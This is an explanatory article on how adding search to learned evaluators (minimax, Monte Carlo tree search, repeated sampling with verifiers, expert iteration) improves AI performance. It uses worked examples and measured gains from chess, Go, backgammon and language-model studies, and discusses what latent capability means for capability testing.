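# Search on top of learned evaluators as a source of sudden AI capability gains

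## What does it mean to put search on top of a learned evaluator?

Many of the strongest AI systems combine a learned evaluator with search. A learned evaluator is a model that has learned, from examples or practice, to make quick judgements, such as estimating who will win from a chess position or suggesting the next step in a half-finished proof. Search is a procedure that generates several possible continuations or answers and compares them before the system commits to one. Go and poker programs, modern chess engines, automated theorem provers and large language models all use some version of this combination.

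A developer can finish training a model and add a search procedure months later. The model may then do better on the same test, even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) haven't changed. This raises the questions of how much search can improve performance, and what the possibility of unmeasured improvements means for forecasts of AI progress and for the tests developers use to decide whether a model is dangerous.

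### Policy, value and search

Search is older than learned evaluators. For most of the history of computer chess, programs searched using evaluators that people wrote by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design in Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, and in its successors. These programs evaluated positions with handcrafted features, such as material and king safety, gave each feature a weight, and ran a fast search over a vast tree of continuations.

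No program can follow every continuation to the end of the game. If each position offers *b* legal moves and a game lasts *d* moves, there are about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess, and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go. That comes to more than 10<sup>123</sup> possible games in chess and nearly 10<sup>360</sup> in Go. The paper's program, AlphaGo, built at Google DeepMind, used two kinds of learned judgement to reduce the number of continuations it had to search.

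A value estimates the final outcome from a given position. The program can search less deeply by stopping after a few moves and using this estimate in place of the rest of the game. AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next step, which narrows the search by letting the program focus on the few plausible ones. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict strong human players' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server.

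Silver, Hubert and colleagues' later program, AlphaZero, gets both judgements from a single network, written (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where *s* is the position and θ the weights. The list **p** holds a probability for every move, and *v* estimates the expected result, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

The same vocabulary fits language models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats the question plus the reasoning written so far as the position, and the next reasoning step as the move. The language model is the policy, since it assigns probabilities to what comes next. A second model provides the value by scoring partial solutions on their chance of ending in a right answer. The simplest search is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring answer. A tree search also scores unfinished answers, so it can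 abandon a line of reasoning that has gone wrong and go back to an earlier step that looked promising.

### A two-move example

A game small enough to work through by hand shows the effect. White has three moves, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluator supplies a policy over White's moves and, for any position, a value between 0 and 1 that estimates White's chance of winning. The numbers are invented.

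| White's move | Policy | Value at a glance | Value after Black's reply 1 | Value after Black's reply 2 | Value if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 60% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Knight to the centre | 30% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pawn forward | 10% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without search, the program compares the initial values of the three moves and takes the pawn. With search, it tries each move and each reply on an internal board and evaluates the six resulting positions. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so each move is worth the lower of the values after its two replies. Taking the pawn loses the queen, so its value drops from 0.70 to 0.15, and the knight move, at 0.50, is now the best of the three. Choosing the move with the highest value, assuming Black picks the reply with the lowest, is called minimax.

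The program used the same evaluator for both choices, but for the second it scored later positions, in which Black had already captured the queen and the loss was obvious. Chess programmers have long relied on looking ahead in this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, was considered accurate only for "quiet" positions, those with no captures or checks still pending, so the engine played out the captures before scoring the position. Looking ahead helps only if the later judgements are better than the first one. If the evaluator had also misread the position after the queen's loss and scored it at 0.80, looking ahead would have confirmed the mistake.

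Search takes more computation than judging at a glance, with six evaluations here instead of three. Both kinds of judgement help to reduce that number. The policy gives the pawn move only 10%, so the program may skip it, which leaves four evaluations. If the program examines the knight move first, it establishes that it can get at least 0.50. Once it finds the reply that wins the queen, it can reject the pawn capture without evaluating Black's other reply, which could not make the capture any better, and this leaves three. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and it is the basis of search in Stockfish and most other traditional chess engines.

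*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek et al., 2024) describes a language model trained on the text of board games. In one chess position, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest. After following its top three candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

### Verifiers, test-time compute and Elo

Nothing in the invented game confirmed that the knight move was right, but other tasks can have a verifier, which is anything that determines whether a candidate is correct. A verifier may be exact or fallible. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, has an exact one called the kernel, a core program that accepts a proof only if it is a valid construction from the axioms. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof,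 a Google DeepMind theorem prover that relies on that kernel.

Most answers in ordinary language have no such check, so developers often train a model to judge them. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides these models into outcome reward models, which score a finished answer, and process reward models, which score each step. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so many developers have a language model continue from a given step several times and count the step as good if any attempt reaches the right answer. A learned verifier of this kind is similar to a value network and, like one, it can be wrong. Handwritten rules can also fail. The survey gives the example of a checker that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

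Test-time compute is the computation a system does when someone uses it, rather than during training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, describes an example. In an international programming contest, a version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50. The system selected those 50 using the contest's public test cases, additional tests generated by the model, and a learned scoring function.

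In games, the usual measure of strength is Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated *D* points higher should score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>) per game on average, with a draw counting as half. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, or roughly three wins in four games, and a gap of 400 gives about 0.91.

An Elo rating is meaningful only within the group of players whose games produced it, so Schultz and colleagues report one rating for their own tournament and a separate estimate, calibrated against Stockfish, for comparison with players outside it. Draws are so common in top-level chess that they compress the scale, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out, so a 100-point gain in chess is not the same improvement as a 100-point gain in Go.

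### Three ways to combine search and learning

Post-hoc search is search added to a model whose weights are already fixed and were not trained to use it. AlphaGo is the standard example. Its networks learned from human games, and then from self-play in which the program drew each move from its policy without lookahead. DeepMind combined them with tree search only for actual play. Sampling a hundred answers from a finished language model and keeping the best is a smaller-scale version of the same method.

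Search can also sit inside training. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the method as an exchange between an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice is a neural network, which plays against itself to produce a stock of positions. The expert is a slower tree search, which works out a strong move in each position. The network then trains to imitate those moves, and the improved network guides the next round of search. AlphaZero learns through a similar loop, by adjusting its weights to reduce

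(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted value *v* and the actual result *z*. The second pulls the policy **p** towards **π**, the move probabilities from the search. The third discourages large weights. This training distils search into the network, which learns to produce without searching answers that previously required a search. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (Modern Descartes blog, 2025) describes the original AlphaGo as one iteration of this cycle that its developers carried out by hand.

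In the remaining arrangement, no separate search program runs when the model is in use. Instead, the model learns to try alternatives within its own written reasoning. Schultz and colleagues wrote out search trees as text and trained their game-playing model to produce such a tree, including evaluations, before naming its move. OpenAI gave o1 no such template. It says o1 learned to notice its mistakes and try a different approach when one failed through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training in more detail. For each question, the training run sampled 16 answers and scored them with exact checks, such as comparing an answer with the known result or running code against test cases. It then adjusted the model's weights to favour answers that scored above their group's average. The model began to check its work,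 reflect and explore alternatives in its reasoning without being explicitly taught to.

Latent capability is performance that fixed weights can reach with more or better search but that nobody has yet observed. Only post-hoc search, which is added after the weights are trained, gives a clean measure of it. Researchers keep the weights fixed, change the search, and measure the difference in performance, called the search gain. Any improvement from adding search to AlphaGo's networks or a finished language model was therefore already within reach of the weights, but a test without search would have missed it.

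Switching off AlphaZero's search shows how much the finished program's play depends on it, but doesn't isolate everything search contributed. The network learned from millions of earlier searches, so its play without search already reflects some of their contribution, and training also fitted the network to the search it guides. Comparing o1 with an earlier model doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning either, because the weights changed too. Varying how long o1 reasons keeps its weights fixed and shows what it gains from more reasoning, but not how much of that gain a better search could have produced with the model before its additional training.

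Some real systems are hard to classify. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network and chooses moves by alpha-beta search, which looks like post-hoc search. But according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network learned from evaluations produced by a moderate-depth search, so it too began with some search distilled into it. AlphaProof is also hard to classify, because it trains at test time. On the hardest problems, it generates variants of the problem and trains on them before trying again. This changes the weights, so it falls outside V and colleagues' definition of test-time scaling, which requires extra computation "without modifying the model weights".

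There is also a dispute about how lasting the distinction is. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* asks whether a model that benefits from search is just under-trained, and would answer correctly at the first attempt with enough further training. If so, search gives early access to performance that more training would also produce. Either way, the gap between performance with and without search is real for anyone who has to judge a particular set of weights today.

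### The four families of cases

The systems that bear on the two questions fall into four families.

| Family | Learned evaluator | Search | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and poker programs | Go: policy and value networks. Poker: a strategy computed in advance through self-play | Go: tree search over moves. Poker: solving the rest of the hand afresh during play | The rules: the final score, or the chips won |
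| Chess and shogi engines | A network that values positions, in some engines with a policy as well | Alpha-beta or Monte Carlo tree search | The rules: checkmate or a draw |
| Theorem provers | A network that proposes proof steps and estimates how hard the remaining proof is | Tree search over proof steps | An exact proof checker, such as Lean's kernel |
| Language models | The model itself as policy, often with a second model as judge | Sampling many answers, tree search over reasoning steps, or long written reasoning | Tests or known answers where they exist; otherwise a majority vote or a learned verifier |

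Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, also group these cases, presenting poker, Go and language models as successive examples of doing more computation at the time of use. Poker fits the term "learned evaluator" least well, because the evaluator in the 2017 program that the slides cite was a very large precomputed strategy with no neural network. The program had still worked out that strategy by playing against itself.

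The last column of the table matters most for how far a result in one family carries over to another. A theorem prover can fail a thousand times and still succeed, because the checker will identify the one valid proof. A chess engine has no such check in the middle of a game and must rely on its own value estimates until its search can reach the end of the game, but it can play thousands of complete games, and the rules determine the result of each. A language model that writes code against good tests is in much the same position as the prover. One that gives advice or drafts a plan may have no reliable check at all, and Schultz and colleagues list the design of good value functions for general conversation as an open problem.

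## Why does the same evaluator do better when it is allowed to search?

Search can improve an evaluator's results in three ways. It can look ahead to later positions, which are easier to judge. It can average many judgements, so that some of their errors cancel. It can produce many candidates and keep one that passes a check. Traditional chess engines depend on looking ahead, a language model that samples a hundred answers depends on checking, and AlphaGo and its successors combine looking ahead with averaging.

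### Looking ahead to easier positions

In the invented chess position where taking a pawn loses the queen, the program looked one move and one reply ahead. Minimax works in the same way at any depth. The program scores the last positions it reaches and works back towards the present. If *v* is the evaluator's estimate, *V* is the value after search, and *s*′ stands for each position that can follow *s*, then

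- *V*(*s*) = max *V*(*s*′) when it is White's turn
- *V*(*s*) = min *V*(*s*′) when it is Black's turn
- *V*(*s*) = *v*(*s*) where the program stops looking.

If the game is over at *s*, the program uses the actual result instead of the estimate. Shannon proposed this combination of minimax and approximate evaluation in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950).

In Go, later positions are easier to judge. Silver, Huang and colleagues took positions from expert human games and compared AlphaGo's prediction of the winner with the actual result. The error shrank as the game went on, because fewer moves were left to change the outcome.

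Without this improvement in accuracy, minimax can make errors worse. Suppose White is winning after either of Black's two replies, and the evaluator misjudges each of the two positions 10% of the time, independently. Minimax takes the lower of the two values, so a single mistake makes a winning move look like a losing one. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and with twenty replies it would be 88%. The opposite mistake becomes rarer, because if White is losing after both replies, the evaluator has to misjudge both positions to make the move look good, which happens 1% of the time.

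Calculations like these predicted that deeper minimax search would make play worse, yet real programs played better the deeper they searched, a paradox described in *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008). *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) found that a lower probability of error at greater depth is enough to remove the paradox, with no further assumptions about game trees. In the example, if the evaluator's error rate falls from 10% to 1% one move later, the chance of rejecting the winning move drops to 2% if the opponent has two replies. With twenty replies it is still 18%, so a position with many replies needs a much larger improvement in accuracy.

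### Averaging out errors

Minimax passes a single value up the tree, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. An average of many evaluations is less sensitive to any single mistake.

Before Go programs had good evaluators, they played thousands of partly random games from a position and used the average result as its value. *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) describes such estimates as unbiased but high in variance, meaning that they are right on average for the kind of play being simulated, but any single result can be far off. If White wins 55% of the simulated games, a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the mean of *n* games has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*. After 100 games the typical error is still five percentage points, as large as the difference between a 55% position and an even one. After 10,000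 games it is half a percentage point.

The square-root rule applies only to independent errors. If each evaluation has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If a single evaluation has a typical error of σ = 0.2 and the errors of any two evaluations have a correlation of ρ = 0.25, averaging can't bring the typical error below 0.1, however many evaluations the program makes. Averaging therefore works better across evaluators that make different kinds of mistakes. AlphaGo scored each new position with both its value network and a fast simulated game played to the end. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one.

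Silver, Hubert and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why AlphaZero averages over positions instead of taking a minimax value. A neural network can make large, erratic errors. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel them, whereas minimax carries the largest back to the current move. The design worked, but they didn't test this explanation separately. They also note that earlier chess programs using averaging were much weaker than those using alpha-beta search.

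A plain average is flawed in a two-player game because it gives good and bad moves equal weight. The two replies to the queen's capture lead to values of 0.75 and 0.15, which average 0.45, but a competent opponent will always choose the second. The program needs to concentrate its evaluations on the moves a good player would choose, so that the average comes to reflect good play.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

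Monte Carlo tree search does this by deciding after each evaluation where to look next. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. For each move in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and the mean value *Q* of the positions it has evaluated beyond that move. Each simulation has four steps.

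1. **Selection.** From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, *Q* + *c* · *P* · √Σ*N* / (1 + *N*), until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. Σ*N* is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and *c* is a constant.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree and lists the legal moves from it, each with *N* = 0 and *Q* = 0.
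3. **Evaluation.** The network supplies a probability for each of those moves and a value for the position.
4. **Backup.** The program adds one to *N* for every move on the path it followed and includes the new value in each *Q*.

The second term of the score is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so *Q* matters more as the search goes on.

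The invented chess position illustrates these steps. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, the initial values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45 become +0.40, +0.10 and −0.10. The policy is still 60%, 30% and 10%. Let *c* = 1. Every score starts at zero, so the tie goes to the move with the highest policy probability. The same formula applies to Black's moves, with the signs of the values reversed. Suppose that after the capture, the policy gives the highest probability to the reply that wins the queen, and that after the knight move, it gives 60% to reply 1 and 40% to reply 2.

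| Simulation | Score: queen takes pawn | Score: knight | Score: pawn forward | Position evaluated | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | After the capture | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Capture, then Black wins the queen | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | After the knight move | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.17 | Knight move, then reply 1 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Knight move, then reply 2 | 0.00 |

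Before the second simulation, the capture scores 0.70, the sum of its *Q* of +0.40 and a bonus of 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.30. The program looks one reply further and finds that the capture loses the queen. The capture's *Q* falls to −0.15, the mean of +0.40 and −0.70. The knight's bonus has grown to 0.3 × √2 = 0.42, so the program tries the knight in the third simulation and continues from there in the fourth and fifth.

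The program then plays the move with the most visits. Here that is the knight move, which has three visits to the capture's two. The capture's *Q* of −0.15 is still too high, because the mistaken first evaluation counts for half of the average. Further visits would bring it closer to −0.70, because Black would keep choosing the reply that wins the queen. A real search runs many more simulations. In training, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

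### Trying many times and checking the results

A system with a verifier can also gain from search by making many complete attempts and returning one that passes, without looking ahead or averaging.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

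1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With a perfect verifier, which accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one, the system returns a correct answer whenever at least one attempt is correct. For a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance of this in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. The chance is 18% with 10 attempts, about 50% with 35, and 99% with 228.

For small *p*, the formula is close to 1 − *e*<sup>−*pk*</sup>, the form given in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). This depends only on the product *pk*, so a model that is half as likely to succeed needs twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 programs per problem from Pythia, a family of small language models, on a set of programming-contest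 problems, and none of the Pythia models solved any of them.

Shared mistakes, which limit averaging, appear here as a very low *p* on the problems in the model's blind spot. The attempts are still independent, because each is a fresh random draw from the same model. The formula's assumption of a perfect verifier is weaker than its assumption of independence, since a fallible verifier will also accept some wrong answers.

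### Why checking is often easier than producing

Anyone with a verifier can produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the gap in difficulty between producing and checking a solution is therefore the computation the search requires. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search is essentially the P versus NP question, which remains open.

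Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) contrasts finding a chain of deductions from premises to a conclusion with checking a chain that someone else has supplied. If a proof has ten steps and there are twenty plausible inferences at each, there are about ten trillion possible chains. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows in one of them.

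Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured how much more work it takes language models to find answers on the web than to check them. One question asked for a 1992 video game that met several obscure conditions about other games in its series. Finding the game means looking through a great many candidates, while checking a candidate takes a few searches. On BrowseComp, a test made up of such questions, the open model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. On GAIA, where the searches are easier, the open model K2 used almost as many calls to check an answer (5.8) as to find one (6.2).

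The gap affects where extra computation helps most. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 answered 35.7% correctly by majority vote over eight attempts. Increasing the attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers instead, with about 100 calls, and weighting the votes by the results raised accuracy to 45%.

For other tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing one, or harder. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as calculating it. Following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, even though inventing it takes only a minute. Zeng and colleagues give an example from computer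 security, where a programmer can write working code fairly easily, but showing that it has no vulnerabilities may require an exhaustive audit.

Evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking answers to simple factual questions than at producing them. A model without access to references has only its own knowledge for both. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment that found no such gap for one model on a standard set of factual questions. The paper disputes that the gap is absent for facts, but also cites work on other tasks in which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them.

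People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Someone has to solve the problem or write the tests first, but after that each check takes almost no effort.

### Why returns are roughly logarithmic

In many systems, each tenfold increase in computation improves performance by a roughly constant amount. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo. For Go, the gain was 246 Elo. These are correlations across different programs, whose software was also improving, so they don't measure how much one fixed program gains from more time. The Deep Blue team had arrived at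 a similar figure when planning its hardware, about 200 Elo for each tenfold increase in speed.

In games, deeper search has diminishing returns because the tree grows exponentially. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million, so depth grows only with the logarithm of computation. Pruning and a good policy reduce the number of moves worth considering, but each extra step still multiplies the work. The Elo scale also contributes to the pattern because it is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a gain of 242 points multiplies those odds by about four at any starting level. Averaging also has diminishing returns, because reducing a random error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many evaluations.

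With repeated sampling, the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the failure rate across a whole test falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 coding model, a set of real software issues with unit tests to check each attempted fix. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. They didn't because the 15.9% was an average over easy issues and issues that the model almost never solved.

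To see how this turns exponential progress into a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, suppose a model solves four problems with probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase brings one more problem within reach and adds about 25 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found the same nearly straight line for several models over several orders of magnitude.

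Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when such slow average progress occurs. Using data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the chance of failure falls exponentially on each individual problem. They then proved that, for a large number of attempts, the average success rate follows

−log(average success) ≈ *a* · *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>

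if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with a very low *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. A smaller *b* means more very hard problems and slower progress. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of problems in the test as well as on the model. A test with no very hard problems will show a rapid rise to 100%, and one with many problems at *p* = 0 will level off early.

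### Moving the gain into the weights

A program that searches has to repeat the computation at every move, but training can make part of the gain permanent. In the five-simulation example, the policy began at 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visited the moves two, three and zero times, or 40%, 60% and 0%. If the network trains on these search probabilities, it will give the knight move more weight in similar positions. The next search then starts from a better policy and can use its simulations to look further ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason.

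Anthony and colleagues measured the two halves of this loop separately in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They first trained a network to imitate the moves that a Monte Carlo tree search chose in 100,000 positions. The search used 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. They then added three more batches of 100,000 positions from the network's own play. The final network chose each move with a single evaluation and no search, yet it played about as well as the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

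The researchers then used the network to guide a new search. Guided search won 97% of games against the original plain search, a gain of about 600 Elo points, even though consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%, a gain of about 40 points.

Expert iteration repeats these two steps, with the guided search as the new expert to imitate. Later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier versions that searched. According to Anthony and colleagues, the gain from each round depends on how much stronger the search is than the network that guides it, and on how much of that difference the network can learn. Progress therefore slows when search stops finding better moves or the network can't learn to reproduce them.

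How the training data records the search also matters. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move that the search chose and another on how often the search visited each move. The two predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo stronger. The visit counts show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the network can learn to avoid the more serious mistakes.

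AlphaGo Zero ran the loop from random weights. In its first published run, it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After each round of training, the new network played 400 games against the current best, with both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. The network learned to evaluate positions from the winners of its games, so if it consistently misjudged a position, the results would contradict its estimate. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Distillation didn't make search redundant, since the finished network from a longer run still played about 2,100 Elo worse without search than with it.

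Repeated sampling can drive a similar loop. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 28% of the time. Training the model to favour the answers that pass the check raises its success rate, so later batches will contain more of them. DeepSeek-R1 improved in this way, learning from batches of 16 answers to each question. If the model almost never solves a problem, nearly every batch will contain only wrong answers, and a check that only marks answers right or wrong will score them all the same, leaving no answer for training to favour.

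## How much strength did search add in Go, backgammon and poker?

Games allow unusually clean measurements of how much strength search adds. The gain varies a great deal with the game, the evaluator and the kind of search.

### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s already combined a learned evaluator with search. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, then looked a few moves ahead and adjusted the weights to bring that score closer to the one the search produced. Search therefore helped train the evaluator, as it did in AlphaGo Zero nearly sixty years later.

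*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, training adjusted the network's estimate of the outcome towards its estimate for the next position. To choose a move, the program scored the position after each legal move and took the best. This is a 1-ply search, where a ply is one player's move. A 2-ply search also considers the opponent's reply. With 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, an extra ply multiplies the work by about 400, so TD-Gammon couldn't look as far ahead as a chess program.

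In 1991, the first version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon lost 13 points (an ordinary win counts as one point) over 51 games against top human players. The next version used 2-ply search and lost 7 points over 38 games, but it had also trained for much longer, so we can't credit the improvement to search alone.

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, kept the network fixed and measured how many points a player's moves lost on average compared with the best move, using about 800 test positions. TD-Gammon's network lost 0.0120 points per decision with 1-ply search and 0.0084 with 2-ply search, a reduction of 30%. They estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006.

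Rollouts, a different kind of search, added much more. In a rollout, the program plays the rest of the game many times with random dice, using its own evaluator to choose both sides' moves, and averages the results. Tesauro and Galperin first added rollouts to three very simple networks and had them play thousands of games against TD-Gammon at 1-ply.

| Evaluator | Points per game without rollouts | Points per game with rollouts |
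|---|---|---|
| Simple network | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| The same network, weakened with random noise | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| Simple network with some handcrafted features | −0.32 | +0.04 |

Rollouts raised two of these networks from a beginner's or weak intermediate level to about the level of TD-Gammon. The third, with rollouts, came out slightly ahead of TD-Gammon, though by only about twice the margin of statistical error. Each decision required about a million quick evaluations by the weak evaluator, which took 5 to 10 seconds on 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

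TD-Gammon's network was too slow for full rollouts, so the researchers stopped each one after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the resulting position. This cut the average loss from 0.0120 to 0.0018, well below their estimate for the best humans. However, rollouts by the same network had determined the best move in each test position, so the test may have missed some of the network's mistakes. A smaller network, with 10 hidden units instead of 80, improved from 0.0152 to 0.0032 with 11-step rollouts. This result is less vulnerable to the problem, although both networks had the same input features.

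TD-Gammon's weights could therefore support much stronger play than they had produced with 2-ply search. But strength with search still depended on the evaluator. Rollouts with random moves reduced a random player's average loss from 0.330 to 0.131, about twice the loss of the weakest of the three simple networks without search.

### AlphaGo with parts removed

In Go, Silver, Huang and colleagues tested AlphaGo without its policy network, its value network, its fast simulated games, or some combination of them. All versions ran on one machine with up to five seconds per move.

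| Policy network | Value network | Simulated games | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No (no search at all) | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |

AlphaGo's policy network without search and its search without the policy or value network both rated about 1,500 Elo. Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the tournament, rated 1,929. Combining the search with the policy network brought the rating to 2,416, about 900 points above either one alone. Adding the value network raised it to 2,890.

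The whole program was thus 1,373 points stronger than its policy network playing alone. Not all of that gain came from looking ahead, because the full program also used a value network and a fast policy for simulated games. Adding the policy network to a search that used neither network gained 959 points, adding the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433. Each network still added hundreds of points when the other was present, which fits their different roles, since the policy network narrows the search and the value network shortens it.

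These ratings are only approximate. The policy network won 78% of its games against the search without networks, but its 60-point lead implies a win rate of 59%. Against Pachi, an open-source program rated 219 points lower, the policy network won 55%, while the ratings imply 78%. A difference of 100 or 200 points between different kinds of player may therefore mean little, but errors of that size can't explain a gap of nearly 1,400 points. The ratings also don't show whether AlphaGo broke the trend of earlier Go programs, which had been improving too and ran on less hardware.

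In AlphaGo, a network's strength without search was a poor guide to its strength with search. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained one policy network to imitate human players and another by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning network won more than 80% of games between the two, but the imitating network worked better inside AlphaGo's search, presumably because it proposed a wider range of promising moves. A larger network that averaged its judgements over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against AlphaGo's standard policy network when neither used search, but only 5% when both used AlphaGo's search. Each of its evaluations took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

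### Diminishing returns from hardware

The same paper measured how much strength AlphaGo gained from more hardware when its networks stayed the same. AlphaGo's search threads run simulations in parallel, while graphics processors (GPUs) evaluate the networks. Each version tested had two seconds per move.

| Search threads | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,393 |
| 4 | 8 | 2,564 |
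| 8 | 8 | 2,665 |
| 16 | 8 | 2,778 |
| 32 | 8 | 2,867 |
| 40 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 (several machines) | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 (several machines) | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 (several machines) | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 (several machines) | 280 | 3,168 |

Doubling the threads from one to two added 190 points, but doubling them from 16 to 32 added only 89. With 40 threads, a second GPU added 557 points, but going from four GPUs to eight added only 40. The largest version had 35 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs as the best single-machine version, but gained only 278 points, or about 54 for each doubling of the GPUs. The last step, from 176 to 280 GPUs, may have added nothing, since the larger version won 53% of games against the smaller one, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 67%.

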